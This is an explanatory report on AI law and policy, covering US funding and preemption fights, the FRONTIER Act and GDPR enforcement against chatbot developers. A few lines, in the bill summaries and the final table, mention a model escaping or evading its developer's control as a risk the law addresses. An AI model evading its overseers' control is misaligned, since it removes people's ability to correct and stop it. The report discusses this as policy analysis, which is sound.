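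The governor can veto an AI rule on its own when it passes as an ordinary bill. Gonzalez and Vanel, two of the legislators behind the companion rule, also sponsored the bill on accuracy warnings, which passed almost unanimously. Trade groups that represent OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it, and Hochul vetoed it. According to Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, she wrote that it applied to all generative AI "regardless of context", including artistic work that nobody expects to be factual. Lobbyists can also argue their case during budget talks, but by the time a budget bill reaches the governor's desk, the governor has already agreed to what is in it. The governor can ask the legislature to hold an ordinary bill until late in the year, as MultiState explains, which gives lobbyists months to argue for a veto.

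### The AI in Government Act in the 2020 omnibus

Federal spending laws have mostly set AI rules for the government itself. The main example is the AI in Government Act of 2020, which provided for an AI centre and required guidance from the White House budget office. The House passed it as a separate bill in September 2020, and it became law on 27 December as part of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021, which also contained pandemic relief.

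The guidance had to cover discriminatory effects, how agencies should buy and use AI, and how to remove obstacles to using it. It was due within 270 days, by 23 September 2021. Each agency then had 180 days to publish a plan for following the guidance, or a statement that it didn't use AI and didn't expect to.

The budget office issued the guidance on 28 March 2024, two and a half years late, after President Biden had ordered similar work by executive order. The act set no penalty for the delay. By 1 December 2024, agencies had to stop using AI that affected people's rights or safety unless the system met minimum practices such as testing and monitoring, or they had an extension or a waiver. The Trump administration replaced the guidance in April 2025 and kept a set of minimum practices for "high-impact" uses. The act requires an update every two years for ten years, so later administrations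 can rewrite the guidance but can't lawfully let it lapse. By contrast, a sunset clause ended the act's section on the AI centre after five years, in December 2025.

An omnibus can also change the law for private companies, as the one of December 2022 did for makers of medical devices.

### Paying for the tests: CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal body that tests frontier models. The Commerce Department set it up at NIST in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, without a new law, and renamed it in June 2025. Its early agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, were voluntary.

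An appropriation gives the institute much of what a founding statute would, because it pays for staff to design tests, such as one for whether a model helps with a cyberattack, and for the computing power to run them. In March 2024, Congress made up to $10 million available for the institute in that year's spending package. The 2026 package appears to have provided up to the same amount. By comparison, the 2026 defence act authorised $150 million a year for the programme that restricts American investment in Chinese technology.

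"Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so NIST could comply and spend much less. The legal force of such figures also depends on where Congress puts them. Appropriations acts usually give an agency a large sum for broad purposes, and an explanatory statement divides it among programmes. Agencies normally follow the statement because the same committees will decide their funding next year. But in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) the Supreme Court held that courts could not review the Indian Health Service's decision to end a programme for disabled children that it had funded from a lump sum. Congress had mentioned the programme in committee reports but not in the appropriations acts. Legislators who want to guarantee CAISI a sum must therefore write the amount into the act.

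Federal fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026. When Congress has not finished its spending bills by the start of a fiscal year, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which funds agencies at about the previous year's rate and generally bars them from starting new activities. Under one, CAISI could continue its existing tests but would struggle to hire for a new type of test, even if models were changing quickly. Establishing the centre in statute would make its existence more secure, but its funding would still depend on yearly appropriations.

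### Forbidding an agency to spend

Congress can also stop oversight by refusing to fund it. Federal officials may not spend money that Congress has not provided, and doing so knowingly is a crime. A rider that begins "none of the funds made available by this Act may be used to" therefore ends the activity it names.

The clauses on medical marijuana show how strong a spending ban can be. The drug remained illegal under federal law, but since December 2014 Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to prevent states from carrying out their own medical marijuana laws. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the department could not spend money prosecuting people who had fully complied with those state laws. These people had still broken federal law and could be prosecuted if Congress dropped the clause.

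A vague spending restriction can discourage work it doesn't prohibit. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using its injury prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". The clause didn't prohibit research on gun injuries, but Congress also cut the centre's budget by about the amount it had spent on that research, and the agency largely stopped studying the subject for two decades. Congress provided dedicated money for this research again in the spending law for 2020.

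A similar clause for AI could forbid the Commerce Department to spend money on testing models before their release. The tests would stop, though CAISI would still exist and developers' legal rights and duties would not change. A clause could also push an agency to act by withholding part of its travel or office budget until it published an overdue assessment. The budget office might have issued its AI guidance sooner under such a condition.

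Spending clauses usually expire with the fiscal year. They also apply only to the money in the act that contains them, so an agency with income from fees may be able to use it to continue a restricted activity. They can't directly order a private company to do anything. Congress can attach conditions to money that companies or states want, as Republicans tried to do in 2025 to hold back state AI laws, but a developer that takes no federal money can ignore the conditions.

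## Can the same bills be used to remove AI rules?

Congress can override state AI laws, and its leaders have twice tried to do so through a bill on another subject. In 2025 they put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget reconciliation bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Later that year they tried to add a similar measure to the defence act for fiscal year 2026 but gave up before any vote. Supporters have since turned to an executive order and to separate bills, which offer federal oversight of AI developers in exchange for overriding state laws.

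### The ten-year moratorium

The House passed its budget bill on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. General laws that treat AI like any other technology would have stayed in force. The clause created no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known about the clause and would otherwise have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

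In the Senate, the clause would have needed 60 votes under the Byrd rule, because a plain ban on state laws spends no federal money. Republicans had 53 seats, so Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money. Under his first version, a state had to stop enforcing its AI laws to get its share of a $42.45 billion programme to extend fast internet access.

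The funding condition was no longer formally preemption, because a state could keep its laws by giving up the money. The pressure on states therefore depended on the amount. Divided evenly among 50 states, $42.45 billion is about $850 million each. After the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, asked for changes, Cruz tied the condition to $500 million in new money, or about $10 million per state, which many states could have turned down. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording still put the $42.45 billion at risk.

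Members of both parties opposed the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress against it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It cut the period to five years and exempted laws on child safety and personal likeness, unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day later and proposed removing the moratorium.

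The Senate voted 99 to 1 early on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. Fewer senators opposed the moratorium than that count suggests, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove it once they knew they had lost.

### The defence act for 2026

In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republicans were considering using the defence act to preempt state AI laws, and President Trump publicly asked Congress to pass the preemption there or in a separate bill. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, some Republicans wanted a compromise that would still let states protect children and prevent fraud.

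Scalise announced in early December that the measure would not go into the act. According to MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, more than 290 state lawmakers had written to Congress against it, as had religious leaders, unions and whistleblowers. MacKenzie wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigned against preemption and had reason to credit the campaign. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the Senate's rules let opponents block the measure regardless of how many letters Congress received.

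### Who could stop each rider

The moratorium got further than the defence proposal because a reconciliation bill needs no votes from the minority party. But the procedure that prevents a filibuster also lets senators offer almost unlimited amendments at the end of debate, so any senator could force a recorded vote on the moratorium alone. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove it, they would need only four Republicans to join them.

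The defence act needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans could not pass it without Democrats. Preemption of AI law also falls largely to the commerce committees, so their senior Democrats could refuse to clear its addition to the act. Those who wanted to keep state laws could block preemption without winning a floor vote, by making it a threat to a bill that leaders needed to pass.

A broad ban on state laws was poorly suited to this process because it had organised opponents in statehouses run by both parties. At least one supporter of the bill had not noticed the moratorium when the House passed it, but publicity helped the opposition grow over the next five weeks. Opponents would have much less time to respond to a narrower clause that first appeared in the final text of a large bill.

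### What the executive order can do

Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025, the day after the House passed the defence act without a clause overriding those laws. The order told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and, as far as federal law allowed, withhold some of the remaining broadband money from states that had them. The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission had to consider how their own powers might override state rules.

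An executive order directs federal officials and cannot repeal or suspend a state law. Under the US Constitution, state law gives way to the Constitution, treaties, federal statutes, and regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress gave them. The president has no general power to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that has contested each federal preemption move since the order, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. EPIC is right about the president, but its claim is slightly too broad about agencies. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that an agency can preempt state law, but only when it acts within authority that Congress has granted. Congress has passed no statute that clearly gives either commission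 authority over AI models in general.

The task force can still sue, and a court could strike down a state law that conflicts with a federal statute or the First Amendment. An argument that state AI laws burden trade between states would be harder to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

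The president's power to withhold money is also limited, because Congress sets the conditions on federal grants and courts have blocked presidents from adding their own. But a threatened lawsuit or a delayed grant can discourage a legislature from passing a law, even without a court ruling. The order does not seem to have discouraged every state. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which covers frontier developers, later the same month. Illinois lawmakers passed their own bill on frontier models in 2026, shortly before the next major proposal in Congress, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

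### One national rule or many state ones

In March 2026 the White House argued for preemption in a framework for Congress. It called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A developer trains a model once and releases it nationwide, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule for people who never voted for its legislators. States also lack classified information about weapons and foreign hackers. The White House would let states keep general laws on fraud, consumers and children, as well as their say over where data centres are built and how state governments use AI.

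Supporters also point to the cost of complying with many different rules. A small company that sells hiring software in 30 states does face that cost. The cost to frontier developers is less clear, since the sponsors of one preemption bill themselves describe the state laws on frontier models as closely related. A company that has written a safety framework for California can probably adapt it for New York.

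The main argument for state rules is that federal law has no general safety duties for companies that develop AI, so a moratorium would remove state protections without replacing them. States can also try different approaches and correct them quickly, as Colorado did when it replaced its AI act before the original took effect. A federal rule that turned out to be weak would apply everywhere, and changing it would require both chambers and the president to agree.

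The two positions are compatible if Congress enacts a federal rule at least as strong as the state laws it replaces. The dispute is then over which state laws it would replace, what developers would have to do instead, and what would happen if the federal duties expired.

### The Great American AI Act draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that offered such an exchange. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still apply general laws and regulate what happens when a model is deployed or afterwards.

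That boundary is hard to draw. A state law requiring developers to publish a safety report when they release a model could count as regulating the model's development, or as regulating an activity that occurs "upon" deployment. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could preempt all three state laws on frontier developers, in California, New York and Illinois. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the laws that Trahan's office said the draft would displace include a California law requiring summaries of training data and part of another on watermarking.

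In return, frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year would have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Independent, government-licensed organisations would check the largest developers every six months. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and enforce the federal rules.

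The draft would also establish CAISI in statute and authorise $100 million a year for it, ten times the maximum Congress set in 2024. It would protect workers who report AI violations from retaliation.

The timing favours developers. The ban on state laws would start on enactment, but the published frameworks and independent checks would not be due until a year later. The ban and the developers' duties would both end three years after enactment, so they would overlap for only two years. Because each has its own sunset clause, a later Congress could renew the ban and let the duties lapse.

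The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but argued that Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption of state law and somewhat stronger federal powers.

### The FRONTIER Act

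Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the part on frontier models and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, outside audits, and incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Those laws already exist, so the word "new" is puzzling, and a court would have to rely on the exact wording of the preemption section.

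The two proposals differ in what they would take from states and what they would give in return:

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Laws specifically on developing AI models | Laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| End of preemption | After three years | No end date in the sponsors' summary |
| Who must publish a safety framework | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
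| Outside checks | Every six months | Yearly audit, plus continuing assessment of the very largest |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | No dedicated power | Emergency orders from the commerce secretary |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation per day | $10 million per violation per day, for breaking an emergency order |

The main addition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is emergency orders, which would let the secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on current facts. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including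 the president, to restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

The new thresholds cover some companies that the June draft would miss. Suppose a start-up has trained a frontier model and, over three years, spent $3 billion on AI and earned $100 million. The June draft would not require it to publish a framework, because its revenue is too low. The FRONTIER Act would require both a framework and a yearly audit. But a laboratory with the same spending and no product to sell would be exempt from both, because the act applies only to companies that meet a revenue threshold as well as a spending threshold.

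Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the federal rules until Congress changed the definition. It is unclear whether states could regulate such models in the meantime.

Both proposals use the same lenient standard for judging safety. Developers must reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh it, considering the size and probability of each. A company that expects its model to cure diseases could argue that this benefit justifies a considerable risk, and the assessor would have to weigh predicted benefits against predicted risks.

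The FRONTIER Act also leaves out the June draft's whistleblower protections and its statutory basis for CAISI, judging by the sponsors' summary of its nine sections. A new under secretary of commerce would write the rules and license the independent assessors.

Several AI policy groups preferred the revised version. Nat Purser of AVERI, one of those groups, welcomed its narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions in comments posted on Capitol Releases. The comments come from a collection of supportive statements, so they are little evidence of how many groups still object.

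The narrower text would leave in place many of the state rules that the 2025 moratorium would have blocked. The table shows each proposal's likely effect on some of these rules.

| State rule | 2025 moratorium, House version | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois: employers must notify workers about AI in hiring | Blocked | Kept | Kept |
| New York: notices and crisis referrals from AI companions | Blocked | Kept | Kept |
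| California: developers must summarise training data | Blocked | Blocked | Probably kept |
| California's SB 53 on frontier developers | Blocked | Mostly blocked | Blocked |
| General consumer protection laws | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The June draft remains a discussion draft with no bill number. The House sent H.R. 9925 to its commerce and science committees on the day it was introduced, and it was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, had pushed for a markup that month and wanted to add language on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. No committee appears to have approved the bill since then.

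The preemption bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, most likely as part of a larger bill. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, and Smith (2026) expects in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that this could bring a federal standard but leave differences between states. The president could still veto a version with stronger federal duties or weaker preemption.

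### An antitrust exemption in the defence bill

A must-pass bill can also loosen a general law that applies to AI companies. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defence bill earlier in the year.

Antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict trade. Suppose three developers find that their newest models can break into hospital networks, and they agree to delay release for 60 days while they fix the problem. An antitrust authority could treat the delay as an illegal agreement to limit supply, even if its purpose was safety. Lawyers might also advise the companies not to compare test results. Congress removed a similar obstacle in 2015 with a cybersecurity law that lets companies share information about threats without antitrust liability.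 The June draft would have renewed that law.

Text in the 2026 Congressional Record, available through GovInfo, may be the proposed exemption or a related one. It defines an AI security purpose to include testing for, investigating and reducing certain risks, and it counts software, hardware, data and staff as forms of assistance. Sharing staff and hardware goes well beyond sharing warnings. Companies could use this cooperation to learn about each other's products or to agree to slow releases for commercial reasons, so the exemption's effect would depend heavily on who checks that an agreement is really about security.

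Unlike preemption, the exemption would leave state AI laws in place, and it could help developers cooperate on safety. It also has fewer obvious opponents, so it is better suited to a defence bill. No later report appears to confirm that the compromise text of 8 December includes it.

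## What does data protection law require of AI?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever someone uses personal data to build or run an AI system, although it never mentions artificial intelligence. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, such as a name in a chat log, a public forum post or a credit history. The regulation took effect in May 2018, four and a half years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It applies to companies outside the EU if they offer services to people inside it. Each member state has a data protection authority, which can order a company to stop using data and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

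### A legal basis for training

A company needs one of six legal bases to use personal data. Consent is the most familiar, but a developer that collects text from billions of web pages can't ask everyone who appears in them. Most developers therefore rely on "legitimate interest", which requires that they pursue a lawful interest, that they need the personal data to do so, and that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh their own. Those people can also object to the use of their data.

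The European Data Protection Board, which includes the national authorities, applied this test to AI models in a December 2024 opinion. It accepted that legitimate interest can justify training, depending on facts such as whether people could expect their data to be used this way and whether the developer filtered out personal details. It rejected the argument that a trained model never contains personal data. Researchers can sometimes get a model to reproduce passages from its training text, including names, so the board treats a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data is insignificant. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, authorities can fine it or order it to delete the data or, in some cases, the model.

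In a provisional ruling in May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. It found that Meta could rely on legitimate interest as its legal basis, partly because users could object or make their posts private.

The GDPR gives stricter protection to data about health, religion, political opinions and some other subjects, and a developer can't rely on legitimate interest alone to use it. A developer that scrapes the web will inevitably collect some of this data, such as a patient's forum post about a diagnosis. The GDPR allows the use of sensitive data that people have clearly made public themselves, but that doesn't cover a post about a relative's illness.

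### Impact assessments

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to assess the impact of its plans before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The company must describe how it will use the data, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, it must consult its data protection authority before it starts. The company writes the assessment itself and doesn't have to publish it.

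Chatbot developers have not always completed this assessment in time. ChatGPT became public on 30 November 2022. OpenAI gave the Italian authority an assessment dated 19 May 2023, with a first draft from 24 February, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). In July 2026 the same authority fined the company behind Character.AI €158,000, partly because it had prepared its assessment late (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*).

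### When a score counts as a decision

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company may not let a machine alone make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing them a loan, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand a human review, give their side and contest the result. Under the data protection authorities' guidelines, a company can't avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends.

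The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a credit agency makes an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when it produces a score that a lender "draws strongly" on. In that case, a lender had turned down an applicant after receiving information from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but kept the weight of each factor secret. Credit agencies had argued that the article didn't apply to them because they only calculated the score and the lender made the decision. The court rejected this because the lender would then have to explain a score it had not calculated, while the agency that could explain it would have no duty to do so.

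This reasoning also applies outside credit. A company that sells AI-generated ratings of prospective tenants could be making decisions under Article 22 if landlords nearly always follow the ratings. A developer that supplies a general-purpose model to a bank is in a different position, because the bank decides what to ask the model and produces the rating itself.

In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Sending the customer the algorithm would not be enough, because few people could understand it. The court suggested that a company could instead explain the extent to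 which different personal data would have changed the outcome.

Suppose a lender requires a score of 500 and an applicant gets 480. The credit agency could explain that the score would have been 510 if the applicant had lived at the same address for three years instead of one. A company can produce this kind of explanation even for a large neural network, by changing one fact and running the model again. The explanation shows what would have changed the result, but not why the model gives that fact so much weight.

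A company that considers the details a trade secret must give them to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, took the earliest major action against a developer of generative AI. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. Ten days later the Garante provisionally barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended access to ChatGPT there.

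Besides the bug, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not properly informed the people whose data it collected, had no legal basis for training on their data, generated false information about people and did nothing to check users' ages. On 11 April it agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI carried out nine measures, most of them by the end of the month. The table shows the main measures and OpenAI's response.

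| What the Garante ordered | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how it uses their data for training | Published a notice and linked to it from the home, log-in and registration pages |
| Let people object to the use of their data | Added an objection and deletion form for Europeans, and an opt-out for users' chats |
| Correct false information about people, or delete the data if correction is technically impossible | Accepted requests by form or email and continued to research correction |
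| Stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training | Chose legitimate interest |
| Ask users' ages | Blocked users who gave an age under 13 and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
| Introduce real age checks by 30 September 2023 | Chose an outside company, Yoti, to check documents or estimate age from a selfie |
| Run an information campaign agreed with the Garante | Arranged an interview and newspaper notices without the Garante's agreement |

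OpenAI reported on 28 April, two days before the deadline, that it had carried out the first seven measures. The order almost certainly caused these changes, or at least sped them up. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) makes the same point and notes that hundreds of millions of people used the product.

The changes had limits. The early age gate relied on whatever date of birth the user entered. Correcting personal data was even harder, because a language model doesn't store what it has learned about a person in one place, as a database does. A year later, in April 2024, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Austria about the accuracy of personal data in ChatGPT.

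### The fine and the Court of Rome

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned to Italy. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on radio, television and the internet and in newspapers. It found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the March 2023 breach, had informed people inadequately and had lacked age checks. It also found that OpenAI had not shown that it chose a legal basis for training before it began. This finding does not mean that training a model on web data is always unlawful. In April 2023 the Garante itself had let OpenAI choose between consent and legitimate interest.

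The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. It examined only one of OpenAI's ten objections, on whether the Garante had the power to decide the case, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company whose data use affects several EU countries answers mainly to the authority of the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. It incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The court relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless another authority has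 already made a final decision. The Garante, Italy's authority, made its decision nearly nine months after the Irish recognition, when the case had already moved to Ireland under that opinion.

The Garante had foreseen this objection. It sent Ireland the matters it considered ongoing and kept only the breaches it considered complete before February 2024. The court rejected the distinction because a judge would then have to examine the breaches before deciding which authority had power over a case. It also pointed out that other authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

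Two legal scholars, Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, dispute this reasoning in *Establish, Then Escape?*. They think that who can act on a breach should depend on whether it is finished. The duty to report the data breach ran out 72 hours after 20 March 2023, before the Irish subsidiary existed. They doubt that Ireland could punish a failure that ended before the country had any connection with OpenAI, in which case no authority could.

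The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects instead that the Irish commission will take up the allegations. Under either reading, Ireland can act on any practice that continues, such as the use of personal data to train new models. The possible gap concerns breaches that ended before a company settled in the EU. Christakis and Monga give the example of DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment and is under investigation by about a dozen authorities. If DeepSeek opened an EU establishment a month before a fine, every pending case could collapse in the same way.

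The annulment may not be final. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* noted in June 2026 that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court. The article also reports, using figures from Alliance Risk, that about €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018 has been annulled or is being contested.

### What authorities achieved without fines

Ireland has obtained more through negotiation and the threat of court action. In June 2024 Meta agreed with the Irish commission to pause its plan to train language models on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object and measures to remove identifying details. In August 2024 the commission asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to a permanent halt. According to the Cross-Border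 Data Forum, this was the first time a lead authority had used such powers over AI.

These settlements changed how developers handled data but gave other companies little precedent. No court has yet made a final ruling on whether the original training of a chatbot such as ChatGPT was lawful. Canada's government had failed to pass a joint privacy and AI bill, but in May 2026 the country's regulators found that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the outset, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026).

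### The EU's proposed changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding provisions on AI to the GDPR. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several laws, including the rules on cookies and on reporting cyberattacks. The part that delayed deadlines in the EU AI Act became law in July 2026, but the part on personal data is still a proposal.

The Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data, an exception for sensitive data in AI training, and a new Article 88c confirming that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. Member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, dropped the new definition and the Commission's changes to Article 22 from their first draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April they also opposed Article 88c, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively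 closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. On 21 October 2026 they agreed on a position that includes the article again, renumbered 88bis.

White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states' position keeps the existing definition of personal data and would allow the use of sensitive data for AI training, with safeguards.

In noyb's *AI* (2026), the campaigner Max Schrems calls Article 88bis a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. noyb objects that the article would make the use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, and that the safeguards the Council added only repeat existing duties. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, considers the change less drastic, because developers already rely on legitimate interest and the new article would settle a disputed point.

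The practical effect depends on whether developers must still pass the balancing test by showing that their interest outweighs people's rights. If they must, an authority could object to a model trained on leaked medical records, for example. If the article presumes that they pass, the authority would lose its main ground for challenging training, and people would have to object one by one.

The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can negotiate a final text with the Council only after that. Ströbele Romero (2026) found in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in October.

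### Newer rules in the UK, California, Australia and China

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, so it can amend its own version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which also covers digital identity checks, the registration of births and deaths, and a map of underground pipes and cables, replaced Article 22 on automated decisions. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. A British lender can now refuse loans automatically on the basis of legitimate interest, whereas an EU lender would need a contract, a law or explicit consent. The British lender must still tell the applicant about the decision and offer a chance to comment, a human review and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data. The act defines an automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what counts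 as meaningful.

California's rules come from a privacy law that voters expanded in 2020. That law required a new agency to regulate automated decision technology, and the agency's regulations took effect on 1 January 2026. From 1 January 2027, a business that uses such technology for a significant decision, such as one on housing, lending, education, health care or jobs, must notify people beforehand and explain the decision on request. It must also let them opt out, although it can often offer an appeal to a human instead. These requirements apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment.

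An earlier draft of California's rules covered far more AI training, but the agency narrowed it in 2025 after objections from businesses and Governor Gavin Newsom. Businesses must still assess the risks when they use personal information to train a system for significant decisions or for recognising faces or emotions. A company that trains a general chatbot may have no such duty unless it intends the model for one of these uses.

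From 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 requires organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program uses personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The duty also applies when the program does something substantially and directly related to the decision, so an insurer can't avoid it by having an employee sign off on each refusal. The policy must describe the kinds of information and decisions involved, but the Act doesn't give individuals a right to an explanation of their own case or to a human review.

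China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Article 20 commits the state to support research on algorithms, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical rules and strengthen the monitoring and assessment of AI risks. It places no duty on companies, whose obligations on AI come mostly from separate regulations, such as the 2023 measures on generative AI services. Unlike the European, Californian and Australian rules, the article also covers AI risks that don't involve personal data.

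### Dangers that involve no personal data

Data protection law can regulate an AI system only through the personal data that goes into or comes out of it. The table shows how this limit applies to some of the dangers of a capable model.

| Danger | Does it involve personal data? | What the GDPR can do |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot shows one user's conversation to another | Yes | Require security and notice of the breach, and allow fines |
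| A chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person | Yes | Give the person a right to correction or deletion |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Not in any way that affects the danger | Nothing directly |
| A model breaks into a computer network | Only if the network holds people's data | Require the victim organisation to report the breach |
| An AI agent evades its developer's control | Usually not | Nothing directly |
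| A thief copies a model's weights | Only if someone could extract personal data from them | Possibly require security |

A model may learn dangerous biological skills from scientific papers and the genetic sequences of viruses. The papers contain their authors' names, which are personal data, but removing every name would not make the model less dangerous.

A regulator could try to interpret the impact assessment requirement broadly, because Article 35 refers to people's rights and freedoms in general and the GDPR lists physical harm as a possible form of damage. But the risk still has to come from the use of personal data. An assessment could reasonably cover a model that helps a stalker find someone's home, but it would be much harder to argue that a model's ability to design a toxin comes from the use of personal data.

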